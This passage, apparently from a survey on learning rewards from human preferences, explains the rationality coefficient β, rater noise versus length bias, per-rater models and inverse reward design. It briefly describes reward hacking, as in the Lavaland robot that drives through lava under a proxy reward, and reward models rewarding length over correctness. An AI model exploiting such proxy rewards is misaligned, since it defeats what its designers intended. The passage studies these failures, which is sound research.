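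The main user study had 12 participants, who each taught two versions of the robot without knowing how either worked. One version estimated β, and the other took every correction at face value. Participants corrected the cup's height in two tasks and its angle in two others. In one task of each kind, the robot lacked the feature they were correcting. Participants saw the desired path beforehand, so they were all trying to teach the same thing.

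The researchers measured regret, the difference in features between the desired path and the robot's actual one. When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, estimating β made no detectable difference (p = 0.9991). In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning from the version that estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they saw no significant difference in how well it completed the task (p = 0.35) or understood what they wanted (p = 0.46). This is to be expected, because a robot that discounts a correction avoids learning something false but doesn't learn what the person was trying to teach.

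Later methods respond to low confidence by gathering more information. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021), a robot that cannot explain a user's input gives back control, observes the task and adds the new aim to its list. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020), the person teaches the missing feature directly by guiding the robot from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak.

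### What the confidence score misses

A missing feature, a shared bias and carelessness can each lower the company's β, so a low value does not identify the fault. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. The people who lowered the cup gradually had in mind a feature that the robot's model included, but they did not pursue it in the way the model predicted.

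A high score can also mislead, and Bobu and colleagues suggest that this may be the biggest limitation of their work. A flexible class of rewards nearly always contains one that explains a given input fairly well, so a preference that the learner cannot represent looks like slight noise. More input helps only if it is more varied, because a wrong reward that explains some of the varied input will fail to explain the rest. In the laptop example, participants whose input avoided their own bodies but not the laptop brought the robot's pooled confidence back down.

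A single input is especially ambiguous. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), which introduced the method for corrections, warns that one correction is very little data compared with the number of features that might be missing. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) notes that one correction also changes many features at once. It instead lets people move an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the change.

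A reward model built on a large language model is far more flexible than a three-weight reward for a robot arm. It can learn a length bias that raters share as part of the reward, so the company would see high confidence and no sign of the bias. But even a very flexible reward model cannot fit all preferences. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), a coarse representation merges responses that people can tell apart, while a fine one can expose preference cycles that no single score fits.

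A single β also doesn't show which feature is causing the trouble. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replace it with a separate β for each feature. A person may carry a cup past a laptop at widely varying distances because the distance doesn't matter to them, in which case its weight is near zero, or because they are busy keeping the cup upright, in which case its β is near zero. The demonstrations look the same in both cases. Their robot therefore looks for features that vary unusually widely across demonstrations, names them to the person and asks for new demonstrations.

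An experiment with 12 people and a real robot arm tested this. On a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards, new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 when the robot had named the feature. Demonstrations without this guidance made the reward worse by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot's own attempt made it worse by 0.016. The changes were small, but the advantage of naming the feature was statistically clear.

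Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) then extended their approach to pairwise comparisons in *Asking Smarter Questions*. They gave each feature its own β in the Bradley-Terry model and told people which feature to attend to when choosing. In a study with 12 participants, this instruction significantly improved the learned reward. But in simulations, learning could stall or get worse when the robot kept directing attention to the same feature, because the answers didn't show how to weigh that feature against the others.

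The company could try something similar by asking its raters to focus on correctness in some pairs. If they then pick the correct answer much more often, they could already judge correctness but weren't attending to it or were giving it less weight. If nothing changes, they may be unable to check the answers. Either way, the new choices don't show how the raters would trade correctness against length without that instruction.

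### From paths to pairs of answers

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that one formula with a coefficient β covers demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and several other kinds of feedback. These differ mainly in the options the person chooses from. A demonstrator chooses from every possible path, and the learner has to guess which ones the person considered. A rater chooses between two outputs that the learner can see, which removes that source of error.

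However, a single comparison is weaker evidence of misspecification than a single demonstration. A demonstration can be very unlikely under every reward in the set, because the person could have taken so many other paths. But if any reward in the set favours the output chosen in a comparison, that reward gives the choice a probability of at least 50%. Misspecification therefore appears only over many comparisons, when no reward in the set explains enough of them.

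Fitting β against a reference objective is Bobu and colleagues' method with only one reward in the set. In the running example, whose numbers are invented, that reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the two answers are equally long in half of the pairs, and the wrong answer is longer in the other half. The length-biased rater is right 73% of the time in the first half and 38% in the second, or 55% overall. The best-fitting single β is log(0.554/0.446), or about 0.22.

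A careless rater who ignores length and has a β of 0.22 is also right 55% of the time, so the bias looks like noise in the overall accuracy.

The fitted β depends on the mix of pairs as well as on the rater. In the earlier example, the correct answer was longer in half of the pairs, and the biased rater's fitted β was 0.62. If the correct answer were always longer, the same rater's fitted β would be 2.5, and the rater would look exceptionally careful.

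Splitting the pairs by length exposes the problem even in a small dataset. With 50 comparisons of each kind, the expected difference between 73% and 38% is nearly four standard errors. But the analyst has to think of length first. Fitting a β that varies by rater or by comparison is a more general way to look for such patterns, and a likelihood test can check whether a suspected feature improves the fit.

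In the second half alone, the best-fitting β is −0.5. Many fitting procedures cannot find this value because they restrict β to zero or more, as Kaufmann and colleagues do in their definition for human raters. Such a procedure returns zero, which would mean that the raters chose at random, when in fact they picked the wrong answer 62% of the time. Apart from sampling error, noise can lower β to zero but no further. A clearly negative β is therefore evidence of something systematic, and an analyst looking for faults should allow negative values in the fit.

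### The raters' β and the reward model's β

An analyst can score the reward model against the same reference objective by treating the answer with the higher score as the model's choice. Suppose the company's reward model always scores the longer answer higher and gives answers of equal length the same score. If a tie counts as half right, the model agrees with the reference objective in 50% of the equal-length pairs and none of the others. Its overall agreement is 25%, which gives a β of about −1.1.

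The table compares this reward model with its possible raters, and with reward models that copied those raters faithfully.

| Who or what chooses | Right when lengths are equal | Right when the wrong answer is longer | Right overall | Fitted β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length-biased raters | 73% | 38% | 55% | 0.22 |
| Careless raters | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.22 |
| Faithful copy of the biased raters | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
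| Faithful copy of the careless raters | 100% | 100% | 100% | no upper limit |
| Model that scores only length | 50% | 0% | 25% | −1.1 |

The raters' β of 0.22 is compatible with both noise and bias. Comparing it with the reward model's β helps tell them apart, because ranking by score removes noise. A reward model trained on enough careless labels would still score the correct answer higher in nearly every pair, so its β would be far above the raters'. If the reward model's β is no higher than the raters', noise alone is not a good explanation.

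In this example the reward model also does worse than a faithful copy of the biased raters would. The raters usually picked the correct answer when the two answers were equally long, but the reward model failed to learn this. The company therefore has two problems, biased raters and a reward model that cannot recognise correct answers. If the raters had a high β and the reward model a low one on the same pairs, the fault would lie mainly in the reward model or its training pairs.

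The fitted β depends on whether the analyst scores the reward model by its rankings or by its predicted probabilities. A ranking turns every small difference in score into a definite choice, which exaggerates weak preferences. A model that sees only length and learns from the biased raters' choices on these pairs predicts that they will pick the correct answer 50% of the time at equal length and 38% of the time otherwise. Those probabilities give a β of −0.25, whereas the model's rankings give −1.1. Scored by predicted probabilities, faithful copies of the biased and the careless raters would both have a β of 0.22. The analyst can therefore use predicted probabilities to check whether the reward model copied its raters, and rankings to help judge whether the raters' errors were noise.

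Real reward models have behaved much like the one in the example. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 of them on pairs of correct and incorrect responses in several styles. One gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence description of Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a version made wrong by one changed word, and 4.66 to a longer version with the same mistake.

Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model at the time, chose the correct response in 46.6% of the pairs where the wrong one was longer or had more formatting. If each correct response is worth 1 more than the wrong one, this accuracy corresponds to a β of about −0.14. Across all combinations of style, its accuracy was 70.1%, or a β of about 0.85, so the overall β does not show that β was negative on those pairs. These results show that style misled the reward model, but not whether it learned this from its raters, because the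 benchmark does not record which responses the raters would have preferred.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) provides a comparable figure for human annotators. They compared pairs of long answers in which one answer had one to three added factual errors. Excluding ties, they preferred the answer with fewer errors 76.83% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 1.2. Ties made up 18% of judgments, and counting each as half right lowers β to about 0.94.

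How researchers collect judgments can matter as much as who gives them. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. When practising lawyers compared two documents directly, they matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. When lawyers from the same pool scored documents against a list of criteria, their scores matched it only 54.2% of the time. If every difference in quality counts as 1, the two methods give a β of about 0.70 and 0.17. Carelessness is not a good explanation for the lower figure, since the lawyers came from the same pool.

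These values of β cannot be compared between the studies, because a difference of 1 means a few factual errors in one and a step in the quality of legal work in the other. Yang and colleagues also note that every method of judging quality defines quality, so they fixed the intended order of the documents when they produced them. This makes the order independent of the lawyers' judgments, but a low β could still mean that the supposedly better documents were not much better.

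Both of the company's β values depend on the reference objective it chooses. Suppose it decides that the extra length was useful detail and that the raters were right to value it at 1.5. Measured against this objective, the raters' β rises from 0.22 to 1, and the length-only reward model's β rises from −1.1 to about 0.84, although none of the choices have changed. The reward model still cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one of the same length, but its β no longer indicates this.

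## Fitting rationality to each rater and each comparison

The company fitted a single β of 0.22 to all its raters and every pair. Researchers have built several models that instead fit a separate β for each rater or each choice, and many of these learn better rewards. They can do so without showing what was wrong with the labels, even though a careless rater should have a low β everywhere and a biased rater only where the bias matters.

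### Calibrating β against a known reward

Fitting β requires some choices for which the analyst already knows the reward. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, obtain them by telling people what to value. They then find the β that makes the people's choices most probable, which means maximising the sum, over all calibration choices, of

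β r(c) − log Σ e^(β r(c′))

Here r is the known reward, c is the option the person chose, and c′ runs over all the options. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model with the rewards filled in. The learner then uses the fitted β to infer an unknown reward from new choices.

Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on a grid of coloured tiles, where the reward depends on the colours an agent steps on. The learner collected 20 pieces of feedback for calibration and five about the unknown reward. The researchers measured regret, which is 0 if acting on the inferred reward is as good as acting on the true one, and 1 if it is no better than acting at random.

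When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the usual β of 1, and did about as well as the true β. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low, because a high β treats every mistake as strong evidence against the true reward. If a rater picks an answer whose true reward is 1 lower than the alternative's, the probability of that pick under the true reward is 38% at β = 0.5, 27% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5. A learner that assumes β = 5 will almost rule out the true reward after a single mistake like this. Setting β too low does little harm even if the rater never makes mistakes, because the true reward remains one of the best explanations at any β.

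The researchers also simulated people with systematic biases. Some were short-sighted, some cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, and some were too optimistic about the chance of good outcomes. When these people demonstrated routes through the grid, fitting β reduced regret for the short-sighted and for those who focused on intense moments, but not for the optimists. For people who were both short-sighted and focused on intense moments, setting β to 1 gave a regret of 0.37, fitting β gave 0.11, and modeling the biases exactly gave 0.05.

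The fitted β helped here without identifying the bias. Assuming β = 0.5 for short-sighted people, with no calibration, also narrowed the gap to the exact model. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from treating the choices as weaker evidence.

A model can fit people's behaviour well and still infer their reward poorly. In one test, the simulated people were so short-sighted that they valued each future step only a tenth as much as the one before. The noisy-choice model fitted their behaviour almost perfectly, and the fitted β hardly varied across rewards. The inferred reward was still worse than the one from an exact model of the bias, because nearly all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally well.

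Ghosal and colleagues then studied seven real people. The researchers deliberately made routes hard to demonstrate by having the agent move six steps a second and keep sliding if the person did not press a key. People had no time limit when comparing two finished routes. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no detectable difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), since knowing β helped it request the more informative kind. Seven people is a very small sample, and comparing long texts may be closer in difficulty to demonstrating a route than to comparing two routes.

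Suppose the company tells its raters to judge only correctness and fits β to pairs with known answers. If the instruction does not remove the length bias, the length-biased rater again gets a β of 0.62 on an even mix of pairs. In new pairs, correctness still adds 1 to the rater's log odds and length adds 1.5. Dividing by 0.62 gives rewards of about 1.6 and 2.4, so length still counts one and a half times as much as correctness.

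β mattered more in the grid experiments because all the candidate rewards had the same overall size, whereas a single β only rescales a reward model's scores. Ghosal and colleagues themselves caution against treating all human behaviour as noisily rational.

### A scale for each rater

*Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) estimates a β for each rater without calibration data. The method assumes that all raters share the same values, and even then the choices determine only the ratios between the raters' βs. If one rater picks the correct answer 73% of the time and another 62%, their log odds are about 1 and 0.5, so the first rater's β is twice the second's.

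The company can partly check the assumption of shared values. If two raters differ only in β, the ratio of their log odds is the same for every pair of answers. The length-biased rater and an unbiased rater whose β is also 1 both have log odds of 1 when the two answers are equally long. When the wrong answer is longer, the biased rater's log odds fall to −0.5 while the unbiased rater's stay at 1. The ratio changes from 1 to −0.5, so the raters must differ in more than carelessness. The check can't detect a length bias that every rater shares equally, because the ratio would then stay constant.

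Raters also use rating scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied this in PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored AI responses from 0 to 100. Raj models each rating as

rating = a × (reward model's score) + b + error,

where a and b are specific to the rater. The offset b is high for a generous rater and low for a harsh one. The slope a measures how much the rater's scores rise when the reward model's score rises by 1.

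A few ratings give only a rough estimate of a person's slope. Raj therefore moves each estimate towards the average of all raters, a method called shrinkage:

adjusted slope = ω × (rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (average slope), with ω = τ²/(τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true slopes across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. If τ² is 4 and V is 12, then ω is 1/4, so an estimate of 10 becomes 7 when the average is 6. As the rater gives more ratings, V falls and their own estimate counts for more. Raj adjusts the offsets in the same way.

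Across 1,394 raters, the typical error in predicting new ratings was 25.52 points with one scale for everyone, 23.73 with a separate scale for each rater, and 23.33 with shrinkage, which is 8.58% below the error with the common scale. But predictions became worse for 28.1% of the raters. The method needed about five ratings per rater to beat the common scale, and it did worse than the common scale with about three.

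Most of the improvement is irrelevant to comparisons. Shrinking the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, but an offset cancels when the same person compares two outputs. The slope remains because it multiplies the difference between two scores, as β does, but a positive slope cannot change which output scores higher. The share of pairs ranked correctly was 68.34% with or without shrinkage. If the company's reward model favours long answers, this correction will not remove that bias.

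A low slope does not show that a rater is careless either. Raj finds that slopes in PRISM vary mainly because raters have different values, and much less because their ratings are noisy. Someone who cares little about the qualities the reward model scores highly will have a low slope, however carefully they rate.

### Consistent raters with opposite tastes

Differences in values cause more trouble when raters' tastes conflict. Suppose the company has two raters who both value a correct answer at 1 and have β = 1, but one adds 1.5 for length and the other subtracts 1.5. The table shows how often each picks the correct answer, again using invented numbers.

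| Pair | Rater who likes length | Rater who dislikes length | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal length | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Wrong answer longer | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| Correct answer longer | 92% | 38% | 65% |

The combined labels show no preference for length, and the raters only seem a little less reliable when the lengths differ. Fitting a separate β for each rater does not help. Over an even mix of the two kinds of unequal-length pair, each rater is right 65% of the time and gets a β of 0.62, so both look equally careless, although each follows their own values as closely as β = 1 allows. The reward model is misspecified because a single reward fitted to both raters gives length no value, which is wrong for each of them.

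Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, illustrate this with coffee. One simulated rater likes it iced and the other likes it hot, and the dataset does not record who made each choice. If both rank lukewarm coffee second and never make mistakes, their combined choices split evenly between any two of the three temperatures. An analyst would then estimate β as zero, even though each rater is perfectly consistent. In the paper's simulation, the model trained on the combined choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater enjoys.

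Dumoulin and colleagues found the same thing with text. They used two language models as raters, one trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and the other on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. The first picked short sentences over long ones essentially every time, and the second picked long ones about 95% of the time. Together they picked the short sentence about 53% of the time, close to chance. A model trained on their combined choices produced many medium-length sentences. This failure came from combining the two raters rather than from the mix of preferred lengths, because a model trained on the choices of a single simulated rater that favored both short and long sentences correctly produced both.

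Researchers can separate the raters if they record who gave each label. Dumoulin and colleagues separated them without rater identities in the coffee example, but the same approach failed with sentences.

Combining raters' preferences can also create cycles that no individual rater has. Suppose three people rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Richer features can expose more of these cycles. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports tests on joke ratings and sushi rankings in which a reward model's avoidable loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. A more powerful reward model therefore does not reliably fix the problems caused by pooling raters.

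Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe the cost to users. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, always giving the majority's favourite disappoints 49% of people every time. Giving each answer as often as people prefer it disappoints everyone about half the time. Their alternative learns a set of features from all the raters and a separate weight on each feature for each person:

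r(person, output) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

The φs are the output's features and the ws are the person's weights. The weight on length would be 1.5 for one of the company's two raters and −1.5 for the other. A β of zero or more could not capture this difference, because it can weaken all of a person's preferences but cannot reverse just one of them.

Barreto and colleagues tested the model on simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length and number of adverbs. After seeing 10 choices by a new user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Adapting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same 10 choices was no better than leaving it unchanged, apparently because pooled training had not produced features that could distinguish the users.

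They also prove a bound on how far performance on the training data can differ from performance on the whole population. The bound can shrink to zero only if the number of raters grows, however many labels each rater gives. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when each label comes from a new rater. But the company could not then make its diagnosis, because one label per person is too few to estimate anyone's β or taste for length.

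Fitting a separate length weight for each rater can show that two raters treat length differently, but deciding whether a weight of 1.5 is a bias or a value still requires a normative assumption.

### A coefficient for each choice

Some models make β depend on the situation in which a person chooses. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. The resulting reward models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy.

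Horter and colleagues also let β depend on which answer the rater chose. One of their examples is the Linda problem. After reading that Linda studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice, most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. β should therefore be low when a rater chooses that answer, but stay high when a rater answers the same question correctly.

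An AI judge estimates D, the probability that a choice reflects a cognitive bias. Each label then gets the coefficient

β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to 0.5, and k controls how sharply it falls. For CogBias, the larger of their two datasets, Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.4. A choice with D = 0.2 then has a β of 0.998, and one with D = 0.6 has a β of 0.002. In practice, the formula comes close to keeping some labels and deleting others.

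The reward model's loss for each label is −log σ(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected))). This formula shows why no fixed β helped. Suppose a question has three labels for the biased answer and one for the sound answer, and let d be the sound answer's score minus the biased answer's. The total loss is

−3 log σ(−β_biased d) − log σ(β_sound d)

Starting from equal scores, increasing d reduces this loss only if β_sound is more than three times β_biased. A fixed β makes the two coefficients equal, so the biased answer always gets the higher score. The best-fitting d is then −log(3)/β, which is −1.1 at β = 1 and −11 at β = 0.1, so lowering β for every label widens the gap in favour of the biased answer. A random β does not help, because it does not depend on which answer the rater chose. With the judge's coefficients of 0.998 and 0.002, the best-fitting d is about 5.6 in favour of the sound answer.

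The results match this calculation. With three biased labels for each sound one, the policy trained with the judge's coefficients gave the sound answer in 67.6% of CogBias tests, compared with about 1.7% with a fixed β and 42.4% before training. The method scored 82.7% when the two kinds of label were equally common and 53.5% when biased labels were five times as common. With a different base model, Qwen3-8B, and the same three-to-one ratio, training with the judge's coefficients raised accuracy from 45.8% to 60.0%.

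The second dataset, BRU, has only 21 test questions. The method scored 49.2% on it, against about 10% with a fixed β, but its 8.3-point lead over the untrained model was not statistically significant. Horter and colleagues also used BRU to test whether the judge needs to see the rater's choice. Judging only how likely a question was to trigger a bias gave 9.4%, no better than a fixed β, while judging the chosen answer gave 54.6%. A coefficient based only on the question is the same for that question's sound and biased labels, so it cannot overturn a biased majority.

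### The judge's standard of error

The method works only where the judge recognises the bias. CogBias covers 29 types of bias, and the judge identified the more biased answer more than 85% of the time for 21 of them. On those types, accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. On the four types where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Across all types, the Spearman correlation between the judge's accuracy and the gain was 0.84.

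Horter and colleagues add that even a poor judge did not make the policy worse. This is weak reassurance, because the policies trained with a fixed β were right less than 2% of the time and could hardly get worse. They also added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and found that the coefficients still did more good than harm on average. But this test compared only the coefficients and did not retrain a policy with them.

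The experiment also had advantages the company lacks, because the labels were simulated and the right answers were known. Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples of each bias type in CogBias to reverse the judge's scores where they were consistently backwards, and chose k and θ on validation data with known answers.

A judge that can reliably identify the more biased answer could label the pairs itself. None of the baselines trains a policy on the judge's preferences alone, so the experiment does not show how much the raters' labels contributed. It does support the idea that recognising a bias is easier than avoiding it. The judge, a small model from the same family as the policy, identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs after calibration, while the untrained policy gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

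The company's length-biased raters pick the wrong answer 62% of the time when it is longer. The judge's coefficients would have to be more than 1.65 times as high for correct picks as for wrong ones to reverse this majority. A judge that also favoured long answers would make the problem worse. A judge told to distrust length might discount raters who chose a long answer because its detail was useful.

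Even with an accurate judge, the company could not tell whether its raters were noisy or biased. A careless rater who picks the long wrong answer by accident gets the same low β as a rater who always prefers length, because the judge is given the same choice in both cases. Asking each rater about the same pair again would give some evidence of whether the rater was careless or biased.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI model overrule what people explicitly chose risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that time-saving human biases should not pass unexamined into AI systems, whose users may accept the answers without much question.

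The reply is convincing for the Linda problem, where logic determines which answer is right, but much less so for length, because no experiment can establish how much detail a reader ought to want. For length, a low β from the judge would mean only that a choice departed from the company's standard.

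## Inverse reward design: treating the learned reward as evidence

The methods so far estimate how far to trust the raters' choices. An analyst can also start from the finished reward model and check which of its scores the training data support. Inverse reward design (IRD) does this by treating a given reward as evidence about the intended one, but only in the setting where the given reward was made.

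*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed the method for rewards that engineers write by hand. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works on the lawns and paths where she tests it. Later the robot drives straight through lava, which her reward does not penalise. Alice's written reward is a proxy reward, and the reward she intended would have penalised lava. Both would have produced the same behaviour everywhere she tested, so her choice of one over the other is not evidence of how she feels about lava.

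### From one reward to many

IRD assumes that a proxy reward is likely to the extent that it leads to good behaviour in the training setting, where the true reward decides what counts as good:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ e^(β × expected true reward)

The expected true reward is the average true reward the robot earns when it follows the proxy in the training setting. β is again the rationality coefficient, but here it measures how reliably Alice picks a proxy that works well where she tests it.

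Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use linear rewards, in which a path earns w·φ, the sum of its feature values φ weighted by w. If φ̃ stands for the average feature values of the paths that Alice's proxy leads to in training, Bayes' rule gives the probability that w is the true weighting:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees the proxy. The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of e^(β w·φ̃) over every proxy Alice could have written, each with its own φ̃.

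To illustrate the formula, suppose the training setting has only two routes, one over dirt and one over grass, and half of the possible proxies lead to each. Alice's proxy leads to the dirt route. If the true reward values the dirt route at 1 and the grass route at 0, the chance of such a proxy at β = 1 is 73%. Neither route crosses lava, so this chance is the same whether or not the true reward penalises lava, and the proxy leaves the relative probability of those two rewards unchanged. If the true reward instead values the grass route at 1 and the dirt route at 0, the chance is only 27%, so Alice's proxy makes that reward less probable relative to the other two.

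Dividing by Z(w) prevents a reward function from seeming more probable just because it gives every route a higher reward. Adding 10 to the reward for both routes multiplies e^(β w·φ̃) by about 22,000, although it favours the dirt route no more than before. Z(w) grows by the same factor, so the two changes cancel.

Computing Z(w) is the hard part. The sum covers a huge or infinite set of proxies, and finding φ̃ for any one of them means working out how the robot would behave under it, which is a planning problem in itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations:

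- They sample a limited number of proxies, plan with each, and add up the results. Including the candidate w itself in the sample helped.
- They replace the sum over proxies with a sum over paths, Z(w) ≈ (Σ e^(w·φ))^β. This is equivalent to pretending that Alice demonstrated the task β times, with average feature values φ̃, and inferring her reward from the demonstrations.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in grid worlds they call Lavaland. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, with targets to reach. The test maps are 5% lava. The researchers compared how often the robot entered lava when it took the proxy literally and when it used IRD.

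To plan with an uncertain reward, the IRD robot samples weightings from the posterior and chooses the path that does best when each step is scored by the least favourable weighting in the sample. Maximising the average reward would ignore the uncertainty, because it is the same as planning with the average weighting.

Two simple versions of the experiment reproduce two ways a proxy can fail. In the side-effect version, the robot has a feature that indicates lava, but no lava appears in training, so every weight on that feature leads to the same training behaviour. In the reward-hacking version, the robot has two sensors that always agree in training, but in the test, lava registers as the target on the first sensor and as grass on the second. The proxy may rely on the first sensor, but a reward that relies on the second would have worked just as well in training. IRD reduced visits to lava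 in both versions, and in the second version the robot headed for targets on which both sensors agreed.

Two harder versions have no ready-made terrain features. Each terrain type instead produces noisy readings on 50 features, none of which is labelled as lava. In one version, the researchers took 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target, gave them rewards of −0.2, 0.1 and 1, and fitted a linear regression from the readings to the rewards. The proxy was therefore a learned model, which makes this experiment the closest of the four to reward modelling. Its predictions for lava were arbitrary because the training examples included none. The agent using IRD avoided lava about as well as in the simple versions.

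In the other version, a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target, and the proxy scored the label. Every method did much worse. With several lava squares on a map, the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one for a target. IRD also worked from the classifier's output, which had lost much of the evidence that lava was unusual. This is discouraging for reward models, which process text through many nonlinear steps before producing a score.

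Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot planning for the worst case avoids all unfamiliar things, even good ones such as a giant pot of gold.

### Length and detail

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not apply IRD to reward models trained on comparisons, so using it for the company's problem extends their method. The reward model takes the place of Alice's proxy, and the pairs that the raters saw take the place of the training map. The reward model's behaviour is then its choice of output in each pair. This evidence supports two candidate rewards equally if they give the same score gaps on all those pairs, however much they differ on other outputs. If the company still has the comparisons, it can compute the posterior directly from the raters' choices instead of from the reward model, using the Bradley-Terry model for the probability of each choice.

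Suppose an answer's reward is w_length × length + w_detail × detail, and that in every training pair one answer has one more unit of each than the other. (These numbers are invented, like the others in the running example.) Raters with β = 1 pick the longer, more detailed answer 73% of the time, which implies a score gap of 1. Every weighting with w_length + w_detail = 1 fits these choices equally well.

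The weightings make different predictions about a long, empty answer, which has one more unit of length than a short answer but no more detail. If all the weight is on length, raters should prefer the empty answer to the short one 73% of the time. If the weight is split evenly, the figure is 62%, and if it is all on detail, 50%. A negative weight on length, offset by a larger weight on detail, would bring the figure below 50%. Standard training produces one of these weightings without showing that the others were possible.

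The posterior does show it. The table gives the standard deviations of two score gaps, assuming each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Raters | Labels | Uncertainty for a training pair | Uncertainty for the long, empty answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 1 | 100 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| β = 0.5 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| β = 1 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| β = 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.71 |

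Rater noise makes the reward uncertain on ordinary pairs, and more labels reduce that uncertainty. The uncertainty about the long, empty answer hardly depends on the raters or on the number of labels for ordinary pairs. Wide disagreement about that answer, alongside close agreement on ordinary pairs, therefore points to narrow data rather than the raters. About 100 labels comparing long, empty answers with short ones would reduce the 0.71 to about 0.2.

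Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, take the general condition from causal inference. A model can learn what each feature contributes only if every combination of features has a nonzero chance of appearing in the data. It cannot separate the effects of perfectly correlated features, and it needs a lot of data to separate those of strongly correlated ones. If the differences in length and detail within pairs follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the longer answer is less detailed in a fraction 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs. That is 14% at ρ = 0.9, 4.5% at 0.99 and none at 1.

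Experiments support treating noise and narrow data as separate problems. On synthetic data, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) found that a method picked out the features that really mattered 20% of the time when data diversity was 0.1 on the paper's scale, and 100% of the time when it was 0.6. Reducing noise helped but could not replace diversity. In simulated robot tasks, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found that ordinary reward models soon stopped improving with more comparisons, because comparisons of the same kind only reinforced their reliance on spurious features.

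Companies normally test a reward model on comparisons held back from training. Length and detail still rise together in those comparisons, so the test misses this problem. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports learned rewards that were highly accurate on such tests but still led to poor policies, even with large amounts of preference data.

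### Estimating the range for a real reward model

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over the weights of a large neural network, so a common substitute is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and see where they disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each combination of model size and task, across three tasks. The 25 models differed only in their random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning.

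On data like the training data, the 25 models in a group were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But they disagreed about which of 16 new outputs was best. In the two tasks that used human comparisons, models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time. Training a policy on one of the summarization models made their rankings differ even more. The comparisons therefore left much of the reward undetermined, as they do for length and detail.

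An analyst measuring disagreement between reward models should use the gaps between responses' scores, since two models can give very different scores while agreeing on every comparison. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the scores of the two responses in each pair towards a sum of zero.

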